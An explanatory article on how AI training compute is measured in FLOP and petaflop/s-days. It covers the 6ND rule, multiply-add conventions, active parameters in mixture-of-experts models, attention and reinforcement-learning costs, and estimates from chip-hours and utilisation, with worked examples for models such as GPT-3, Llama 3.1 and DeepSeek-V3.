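# Measuring AI training compute: petaflop/s-days, how they are estimated, and what they can compare

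## The petaflop/s-day and the terms behind it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Nearly all are additions and multiplications, and the total for a large model has 24 digits or more. Researchers use the figure to compare models from different laboratories, analysts use it to compare countries, and since 2023 governments have used it to decide which models their rules cover.

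For some years research papers gave training compute in petaflop/s-days, but most sources now give it in plain FLOP. Both units measure the same thing and one multiplication converts between them, so the choice hardly matters. Related terms are easy to confuse, because nearly identical words can mean an amount of work or a machine's speed.

### A count and a speed

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, uses a string of digits and an exponent. A FLOP, a unit of computational work, is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two of these numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Multiplying speed by running time gives the number of operations, just as multiplying kilometres per hour by hours gives kilometres.

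The petaflop/s-day comes from exactly this multiplication. "Peta" stands for 10^15, so a machine running at one petaflop/s performs 10^15 operations each second. A day has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 seconds. Hence:

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

The seconds cancel, leaving a count of operations. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that made the unit familiar in AI, compares the petaflop/s-day to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to get a quantity. A training run of ten petaflop/s-days may have taken ten days at one petaflop/s or one day at ten. The post rounds the unit to 10^20 operations, as does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The rounded value is about 16% too high, which is harmless for order-of-magnitude estimates but a nuisance to anyone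 checking a conversion.

Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated how fast an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, runs during training. The chip's highest stated speed is nearly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. He halved that figure because it relies on sparsity, a shortcut that generally does not apply to training, and assumed that a training run gets 40% of the remaining 2 × 10^15, or about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, one chip does 0.8 petaflop/s-days of work in a day. By his arithmetic, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million chip-hours, which is about 14,500 chips running for 100 days.

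People often confuse the count with the speed, and dictionaries disagree on the definition. Higham (2023), a numerical analyst, compared the entries for "flop" or "flops" in six dictionaries and found that five define a speed and only Chambers defines a single operation. Specialists are also inconsistent. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses "petaFLOP" for a count of 10^15 operations, while Merritt's *What Is an Exaflop?*, on Nvidia's blog, uses "exaflop" for a speed of 10^18 operations per second.

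The confusion produces false statements. In 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* said developers must notify the US government of any model trained on 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. Taken literally, the rule would have covered nothing, because that speed would require a hundred million supercomputers in Merritt's exaflop class, each performing 10^18 operations per second. One such machine at full speed would perform a total of 10^26 operations in a little over three years. Another version of the story, published by the Murphy Institute under the same title, omits "per second" from the passage. Specialists in AI policy make the mistake too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, still expands "FLOPs" as floating-point operations per second when it describes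 the thresholds in US state bills.

A subtler error appeared in an online discussion of the post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*. Someone had argued that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops", that the language model GPT-3 needed about 10^23 "flops" for training, and that GPT-3 therefore used ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is a number of operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is a total number of operations. Dividing the GPT-3 figure by the brain figure gives ten million seconds, so if both numbers are right, GPT-3's training took as many operations as a brain performs in roughly 116 days.

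The post recommends writing FLOP for the count and FLOP/s for the speed, and dropping the ambiguous "FLOPs". One commenter questioned whether this was worth the effort, having rarely seen the abbreviation do much harm, and doubted that "FLOP" would catch on as a plural. Another, who had published training compute figures, replied that readers often mistook them for a measure of performance, and blamed a poor understanding of what the figures measure as much as the abbreviation. This commenter thought "petaflop/s-days" helped with this confusion because the name includes both a speed and a length of time.

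### Where the unit came from

OpenAI's May 2018 post *AI and compute* charted the compute used in well-known training runs, measured in petaflop/s-days. The runs ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. Over that span, the compute used in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

"AI and Compute" names three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, data and compute. It focuses on compute because the other two are hard to track. It plots the amount of compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because that amount seemed most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

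Their numbers show why chip speed would have been a poor measure. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 came from one to eight graphics chips, each rated at 1 to 2 teraflop/s (10^12 operations per second), for totals of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. In the next two years the chips were about five times faster, but the totals were about a hundred times larger, at 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Most of the growth came from using more chips at once and from longer runs, which a chart of chip speeds would not have shown.

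Data-centre size gives at most a loose upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Researchers could not spread one training run over as many chips as they liked, because beyond a certain point extra chips added little. The post also notes that most neural-network computing at the time went into running finished models for users.

In 2018, the link between compute and a model's power was only a belief. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. They gave compute in "PF-days", which they defined by the same multiplication of 10^15 by the number of seconds in a day. A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues,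 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, listed compute in adjacent columns, one in petaflop/s-days and the other in plain operations.

Plain FLOP then became more common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 and four later families of models in FLOP alone, and Epoch AI and Our World in Data both use FLOP as their main unit. The growth of training runs is probably part of the reason. Epoch AI notes that runs on the scale of a petaflop/s-day first appeared around 2016, when the unit gave convenient numbers; the largest runs now take a million or more petaflop/s-days. Some papers still use the older unit. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) gives chip speeds in FLOPS and total budgets in PF-days, which makes the two easy to tell apart, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026)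 reports its training runs in PF-days.

### Conversions

Dividing a FLOP count by 8.64 × 10^19 converts it to petaflop/s-days. The table does this for four models and three legal or regulatory thresholds. The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify general-purpose models in the European Union, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define a "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

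| Model or legal line | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5.0 × 10^17 | 0.0058 | Outside estimate |
| First Transformer (2017) | 7.7 × 10^18 | 0.089 | Outside estimate |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1,157 | Regulatory line |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | Developer's calculation |
| PaLM, largest version (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29,000 | Figure in a research paper |
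| EU, high impact capabilities | 10^25 | 115,700 | Legal line |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | 1.16 million | Legal line |

The AlexNet and Transformer figures are OpenAI's estimates of other people's work. The AlexNet paper reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI multiplied the number of cards by the top speed of each and by 5.5 days, then assumed the run had used a third of that speed. The written calculation is easy to misread because "PF" first means the speed of a card and then, in "500 PF", the total number of operations.

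### What happens in a training run

A language model makes predictions from text through many multiplications and additions. It multiplies mostly by its parameters, also called weights, which are adjusted during training. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters. Some models use only a share of their parameters, called the active parameters, on any one piece of text. For example, Brown and colleagues calculate that Google's T5 model uses half of its parameters for each piece.

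Those pieces are called tokens, and they can be short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Kaplan and colleagues collected text containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Confusing the two units would make a compute estimate wrong by the same factor.

Training handles each batch of text in two stages. In the forward pass, the model takes in tokens and predicts what comes next. The backward pass starts from the error in that prediction and works back through the layers, calculating how a change in each parameter would have altered the error. As Epoch AI explains, this takes two calculations at every layer, one to find the adjustment for the layer's own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass takes about twice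 as much as the forward pass, and training on a token takes about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

Developers usually train a model in more than one phase. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what worked. The GPT-3 figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days covers only pretraining, because Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. California's 10^26 threshold applies to compute from both phases, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

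### One multiply-add is two operations

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Estimates of training compute count this step, called a multiply-add, as two FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues follow this convention, as do Brown and colleagues, who count one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token in the forward pass.

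The other convention, which counts a multiply-add as one operation, is older. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Higham recounts, numerical analysts used "flop" to mean a multiply-add plus fetching and storing the numbers. The present meaning took hold after 1989, when the second edition of the textbook *Matrix Computations* redefined the word as a single operation. Many chips can now perform a "fused multiply-add" as one instruction, in the time of a single addition or multiplication, and some of the software tools that count a model's operations record it as one. Epoch AI counts it as two because Nvidia appears to do so when stating a chip's top speed.

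Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two halves the compute figure. Counted this way, GPT-3's training comes to 1.57 × 10^23 operations, or about 1,820 petaflop/s-days. The error could affect whether a model appears to cross a legal threshold. A developer whose software reports 6 × 10^24 multiply-adds as "FLOPs" would seem to be under the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the run actually took 1.2 × 10^25. The AI Act's definition, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which on its face counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The same error can occur when someone divides a count of multiply-adds by a chip's peak FLOP/s, which makes the chip's utilization appear to be half its actual value.

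Even careful sources use these labels loosely. For DQN, a system that learned to play video games, OpenAI counts about 2.55 million add-multiplies per forward pass, calls them "2.5 MFLOPs" on the next line, and only then multiplies by two. Kaplan and colleagues describe their forward-pass total as a number of "add-multiply operations" although it already includes the factor of two. Both final figures are right, but a reader who copies the intermediate number could easily double it unnecessarily or fail to double it when needed.

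Conventions also differ for other operations. Higham counts a square root as one operation, whereas a slide on Netlib, a long-running repository of mathematical software, counts it as four. This barely matters for neural networks, because multiply-adds vastly outnumber all other operations. Number format matters more, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication once, however many bits the numbers had, and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Two runs with equal counts may therefore have needed quite different amounts of hardware and time.

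## Counting the operations in a training run

A language model's size and the amount of text it processes in training are usually enough to estimate its training compute. The rule is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and researchers still use it for most language models. It omits some operations and is badly wrong for certain kinds of models and training.

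### Two operations forward, four back

For example, a layer that turns three input numbers into two output numbers has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. In the forward pass, the layer computes each output by multiplying the three inputs by their parameters and adding the results. This takes six multiply-adds, or 12 FLOP, which is two FLOP per parameter.

The backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. The computer first calculates an error signal for each of the three inputs by multiplying each of the two outputs' error signals by the parameter that links that output to the input, then adding the results. This takes six multiply-adds. Then, for each parameter, it multiplies the input by the error signal of the output that the parameter connects it to, and adds the product to a running total for the batch. This takes another six multiply-adds.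 The backward pass therefore takes 24 FLOP and the full cycle takes 36, or six per parameter.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, shows that the arithmetic is the same for a layer of any size. The arithmetic changes if developers freeze some of the parameters, as in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which describes training small add-ons inside a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Error signals still have to pass through the fixed parameters, so each fixed parameter requires four operations per token instead of six. Training a small add-on can therefore take about two-thirds as many operations per token as training the whole model.

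Epoch AI examined when the backward pass doesn't take twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the first layer, the two passes take the same number, because there is no earlier layer to send error signals to. Updating the parameters at the end of each batch adds about 18 operations per parameter with Adam, a common method, which can raise the ratio to three to one in a small network with tiny batches. In a large language model, this effect is negligible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on batches of up to 16 million tokens, so each parameter took part in up to about 96 million other operations per batch. Epoch AI also tried to measure the ratio with a profiler, a tool that records what a program does. The profiler miscounted the operations in the backward pass, but Epoch AI concluded that the ratio was very likely two to one with the errors removed.

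D is the number of tokens processed, which can be much larger than the dataset. If a model makes four full passes over the data, called epochs, every token counts four times. Older image models were trained for many epochs. For one version of ResNet, an image-recognition network, OpenAI multiplied 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image by two, by three for the forward and backward passes, by 1.2 million images and by 128 epochs. The result is about 10^19 FLOP. Omitting the epochs would make the estimate 128 times too low.

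Training a small model can also take a lot of compute if the model processes enough text. *UberWeb* (2026) applies 6ND to a list of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It estimates that this training took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 used with about a hundred times as many parameters.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Hence:

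6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about 439,000 petaflop/s-days. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The match suggests that the inputs are right, but it is weak evidence for the 6ND rule, because Meta may well have used the same rule. It may not have used exactly 6ND, though, because elsewhere the paper pairs the same budget with a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5% more.

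### DeepSeek-V3 and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, separate blocks of parameters called experts do much of the computation. Each of these layers has 257 experts. One processes every token, and a small router selects eight of the other 256 for each token. The remaining 248 aren't used for that token in the forward or backward pass, so they add no operations to its total.

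According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. N should be the active number:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the layer sizes, which make the active parameter count easy to check. Each layer has 187 million parameters for attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on other tokens in the text. Nine experts, at 44 million parameters each, add 396 million. The three layers without experts have a single block of the same size instead. Each token therefore uses about 583 million parameters per layer, or 35.6 billion across all 61 layers. The routers and the final output layer bring the total to 36.6 billion, and the table that turns each incoming token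 into numbers brings it to 37.6 billion.

| Model | N | D | 6ND, in FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 | 439,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10^24 | 38,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters (wrong) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 5.96 × 10^25 | 690,000 |

Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters makes the compute estimate 18 times too high. The model would seem to have used more than 1.5 times as much compute as Llama, when it used about a tenth as much. The estimate would also be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct count is about a third of that threshold.

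*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows the same split across many large models. The forward cost of the dense models is close to 2N, while that of the mixture-of-experts models is far below it. The paper also lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. The extra 14 billion belong to a module that predicts one further token ahead during training and that users can discard after training. Judging by the layer sizes, this module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, including an output layer it shares with the main model. This adds roughly 4% to the training compute.

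### Attention over long texts

The 6ND rule counts only operations that involve parameters, so it leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention. For each token, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is, then combines information from those tokens according to the scores. Longer texts have more pairs of tokens to score and combine.

Kaplan and colleagues put this extra cost at 2 × layers × context × width per token in the forward pass. Context is the length of the text in tokens, and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Training triples the cost, as it does for everything else, so a fuller rule is:

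C ≈ (6N + 6 × layers × context × width) × D

In a model of the standard shape, N is about 12 × layers × width², so the extra term divided by 6N is context / (12 × width). Kaplan and colleagues ignored the term because most of their models were wide and their texts were only 1,024 tokens long.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training, attention adds about 4% to the operations that use the parameters. It adds 10% at around 20,000 tokens and 67% at 131,072, the length of the longest texts in the training. At about 197,000 tokens, attention would take as many operations as the parameters do. Smaller models reach that point at shorter lengths because they are narrower. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family reaches it at about 60,000 tokens.

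DeepSeek-V3 shows that the attention term can matter even for short texts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the model takes about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while the 6ND rule gives 222 billion. The model's attention uses unusually many operations for its number of active parameters. In every layer, 128 attention heads each compare lists of 192 numbers and blend lists of 128, which takes about 31 billion operations per training token. Adding this to 6 × 36.6 billion, or 220 billion, gives almost exactly 250 billion. With the extra prediction module, the total for pretraining is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17% more than 6ND gives.

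Zhao and colleagues also give 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B, which is within 1% of the rule's estimate. Their figure for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters is 394 billion, which is 9% below the estimate. Attention can't explain the shortfall, since it only adds operations.

Published counts differ partly because they treat attention differently. A language model must not look ahead, so about half of all possible pairs of tokens are irrelevant, but some counts include them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) does, and its attention term is twice that of Kaplan and colleagues. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares several papers' conventions, counts only the relevant half. Zhao and colleagues report both versions for the same work in training DeepSeek-V3, an average of 432 trillion operations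 per second per chip with all pairs included and 385 trillion without the irrelevant ones.

The rule is least reliable when developers train on very long texts. After the main run, DeepSeek trained its model for 1,000 steps on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 steps on texts of up to 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in all. The rule gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for this stage, but including attention raises the figure to about 10^23, nearly four times as high. The higher figure is still about 3% of the main run's compute.

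Meta did more of this, with about 800 billion tokens in texts whose length grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It is not entirely clear from Meta's paper whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these. If they are extra and all came in texts of the maximum length, Llama's total would be about 13% above 3.79 × 10^25. An error of that size would rarely change a comparison between models.

### Embeddings, recomputation and images

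A model first looks up each token's list of numbers in a table called the embedding. The table may hold billions of parameters, but the lookup takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero operations. The output layer is just as large, but the model does multiply by it to score every token that might come next.

Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N and the output layer's work out of their compute estimate. This hardly matters for a big model. The input table of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has about 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total. But one of the smallest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had two layers and a width of 128, which gives an N of about 390,000. Its output layer needed 6.4 million multiply-adds per token, 16 times as many as the parameters counted in N. The omission therefore matters when researchers use tiny models to predict the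 behaviour of large ones.

Recomputation adds operations without changing the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard them and calculate them again when needed. If they do this for the whole model, each token requires a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper includes these extra operations in its count.

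Meta trained without recomputation at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. With full recomputation, its chips would have performed about 5.1 × 10^25 operations to produce the same model. DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that take little compute, which added about 3% to its operations, judging by the sizes of the matrices involved. Leaving recomputation out of the count makes sense for comparing models, but the gap can confuse people who compare 6ND with a record of the operations the chips performed.

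The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the number of operations in an image model. Many image models use convolution, which slides a small filter across the picture and applies the same parameters at every position. The first layer of DQN, a game-playing system, has 3,072 parameters and uses each one at 400 positions, for 1.2 million multiply-adds. For the whole network, doubling the parameter count gives only about a quarter of the operations in a forward pass. Epoch AI therefore recommends doubling the number of connections, which counts a parameter each time the network uses it.

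Models that combine video and text need a separate calculation for each part. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026) estimates the training compute of such a model, with 6.5 billion parameters for language and 0.7 billion for vision. It counts the tokens that go through each part and multiplies that count by the part's number of parameters. Multiplying all the tokens by the combined number of parameters would include operations that don't happen, because the language parameters aren't used when tokens go through the vision part.

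### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to write it first, and every token it writes costs a forward pass, or about 2N operations. Training on that token then costs the usual 6N. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the general formula:

C ≈ 2N × (tokens sampled) + 6N × (tokens used in updates)

Many methods need further passes. A common one, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question, then makes it more likely to produce those that score better than the rest of the group. Developers often also run each answer through a frozen reference copy to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

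| Pass | FLOP per token | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2N | Whenever the model produces its own training text |
| Reference copy | 2N | If the method limits drift from a reference model |
| Probabilities under the model that wrote the answers | 2N | If the software calculates them in a separate pass |
| Update | 6N | For each token used to adjust the parameters |

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N operations per token with a reference copy and 8N without one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses 10N, rising to 12N if the old probabilities need a separate pass. That paper also tests a method that makes random changes to the parameters and keeps the ones that work. This method needs only 2N operations per token because it has no backward pass.

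Some training methods use additional models, such as a reward model that scores the answers and a value model that predicts the score at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts each model's operations from its own dimensions, since these models can differ in size from the one being trained.

All these multiples assume that the model trains once on every token it generates, which is often false. In *Watching Itself Watch*, the model generates eight answers for training and four more used only to calculate a reward. The operation count should therefore include generation for all twelve answers but the update for only eight. The model also processes the video once and shares the result among the eight answers, so counting a separate pass for each answer would overestimate the total.

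The imbalance can be far greater. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports on an agent with 8.2 billion parameters that used 89% of its compute for generation and 11% for updates. Since an update takes three times as much compute per token, the model must have processed about 24 tokens in generation for every token it trained on. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would give about a ninth of the actual compute, while applying it to all the generated tokens would give more than two and a half times the actual compute.

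The effect on a model's total depends on how much reinforcement learning its developer does. For DeepSeek-V3, all of post-training took about 0.2% of the chip-hours, so even a large error there would barely change the total. For models with long reinforcement learning runs, an outsider needs to know two token counts and which passes the method used, in addition to the pretraining figures. Whether such work should count towards training compute at all is a separate question.

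### Counting layer by layer

When a model doesn't fit the simple rule, researchers can count its operations layer by layer. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI does this for the larger model in *Attention Is All You Need*. That 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

The model has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers. The encoder reads a sentence and the decoder writes its translation. Each pair contains two feed-forward blocks, which expand a list of 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrink it again. Each of these blocks needs 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096, or about 17 million, operations per token. Each pair also contains three attention blocks, which Epoch AI counts as 2.6 million operations each. The six pairs come to about 250 million operations, and the final output layer adds 61 million, for a forward pass of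 310 million operations per token. Epoch AI triples this for training and multiplies it by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches, which gives 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP.

The attention figure appears too low, because the calculation gives each attention head an input of 64 numbers, but in this model every head takes in all 1,024. Correcting that raises each attention block to 8.5 million operations and the total to about 9.3 × 10^18. The simple rule, with the paper's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, and OpenAI's estimate is 7.7 × 10^18. These differences are small for the field. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three.

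Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from chips and hours whenever a developer has published enough detail. A calculation from hardware usually requires an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, and a wrong guess within that range can change the estimate by up to two-thirds. Counting operations requires N and D but not utilisation.

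## Estimating compute from chips, hours and utilisation

Some developers don't publish the number of parameters or tokens but do say which chips they used and for how long. That is enough for a different kind of estimate:

C = chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation

Peak throughput is the highest speed that a chip's maker states for it, in FLOP/s, and utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. The training time has to be in seconds. Developers often combine the number of chips and the training time into chip-hours or chip-days, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

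Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Assuming 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The calculation is shorter in petaflop/s-days, because 2,500 V100-days × 0.125 petaflop/s × 0.3 utilisation gives about 94 petaflop/s-days. The developer reported only the V100-days. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format and the utilisation.

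### AlexNet and other models, estimated both ways

If a developer publishes enough detail, the chip-time estimate can be checked against a count of operations. OpenAI did this for several models in its 2018 post. For AlexNet, which trained on two GTX 580 graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, the chip-time estimate is:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

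The count starts from 1.2 million images, 90 passes over them and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Doubling for the two operations in a multiply-add and tripling to include the backward pass gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, according to OpenAI, though the rounded inputs in its post multiply to 0.0056. At full speed, the two cards could have done 0.0174 petaflop/s-days in 5.5 days, so the count implies a utilisation of about 31%, close to the assumed third.

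The table gives the training compute of five models from the post, in petaflop/s-days. The last column divides each count by what the chips could have done at peak.

| Model | By counting | By chip time | Utilisation assumed | Utilisation implied by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 33% | 31% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 33% | 30% |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 33% | 32% |
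| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 50% | 62% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 33% | 23% |

Two of OpenAI's results don't match the inputs printed beside them. The inputs multiply to 0.13 petaflop/s-days for Seq2Seq, using the counting method, and to 0.10 for VGG, using the chip-time method. Neither error matters much, because OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three. It warned that the chip-time method could easily be off by a factor of two, and occasionally more.

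The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI had advantages that most outsiders lack. It based its usual 33% utilisation figure on its experience of training similar models on similar chips, and in most cases it confirmed its estimates with the people who had built the models. For ordinary processors (CPUs), it assumed only 17% utilisation.

### Why chips run below their peak

The peak is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. In practice, they often wait for data from memory. Epoch AI notes that the speed of arithmetic has grown faster than the speed of memory, which has made this problem worse. In its tests of image networks on single chips, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%, and it considers higher utilisation very unlikely even when no work has to be coordinated between chips.

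Chips in a cluster also have to exchange results. DeepSeek-V3 trained on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with export rules. Zhao and colleagues report that the H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. During training, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each chip's processing units for communication, and those units did none of the model's arithmetic.

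Another loss comes from splitting a model by layers. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. The later groups sit idle at the start of each training step until the first results reach them, and the groups that finish early sit idle at the end. Zhao and colleagues timed a step of DeepSeek-V3's training at 19.9 seconds, of which about 2.1 seconds, or 10%, was idle time of this kind. Updating the parameters took another 0.3 seconds.

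Larger clusters tend to be less efficient. When Meta doubled the number of chips training Llama 3.1 405B from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. The amount of text per training step stayed the same, so each group of chips had less to work on at a time. Meta's engineers also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

Failures are more disruptive because all the chips in a run work in step, so one broken chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, but its chips still did useful training for over 90% of the time. Restarts had a larger effect on the training of Beam, a mixture-of-experts language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives pretraining utilisation as 21% during steady running, but 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included.

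The utilisation used in an estimate should cover the same hours as the chip-hour figure, but developers record hours in different ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours by training stage. The 4,977 hours for the stage that trained the model on long texts cover all the time the cluster was reserved, including start-up and recovery. A utilisation measured only during steady training would be too high for those hours. The list also leaves out discarded runs and retries.

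### Model FLOP utilisation and hardware FLOP utilisation

Published utilisation figures come in two kinds. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, counts only the operations that the model's design requires for one forward and one backward pass:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform. It differs from model FLOP utilisation (MFU) mainly by including recomputation, the forward-pass work that chips repeat to save memory.

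*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), for example, timed a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A training step took 18.13 seconds when the chips recomputed all activations. It took 13.75 seconds when they recomputed only some attention steps, whose results take up a lot of memory but need few operations, and stored the other results. The faster run had an MFU of 51.4% and an HFU of 52.8%.

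The slower version did the same useful work in 18.13 seconds, so its MFU was about 39%. A full extra forward pass adds a third to the operations, so its HFU was about 52%. The chips were almost equally busy in both versions, but a quarter of the operations in the slower one repeated earlier work.

MFU is the right measure for estimating training compute, because multiplying it by chip-hours and peak throughput gives a figure comparable with 6ND. Using HFU instead would make the estimate up to a third too high for a run with full recomputation. The Google researchers who built PaLM proposed MFU in 2022 as a fairer way to compare systems. They reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM's largest version, so using HFU would raise an estimate of its compute by 25%.

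Older utilisation figures are often HFU but not labelled as such. Epoch AI's guide lists 43 to 52% for Megatron-LM, a 2021 project by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft. That range includes the extra forward pass used for recomputation. Without it, the range is about 32 to 39%, so part of the apparent difference between Megatron-LM and later projects comes from how utilisation is defined.

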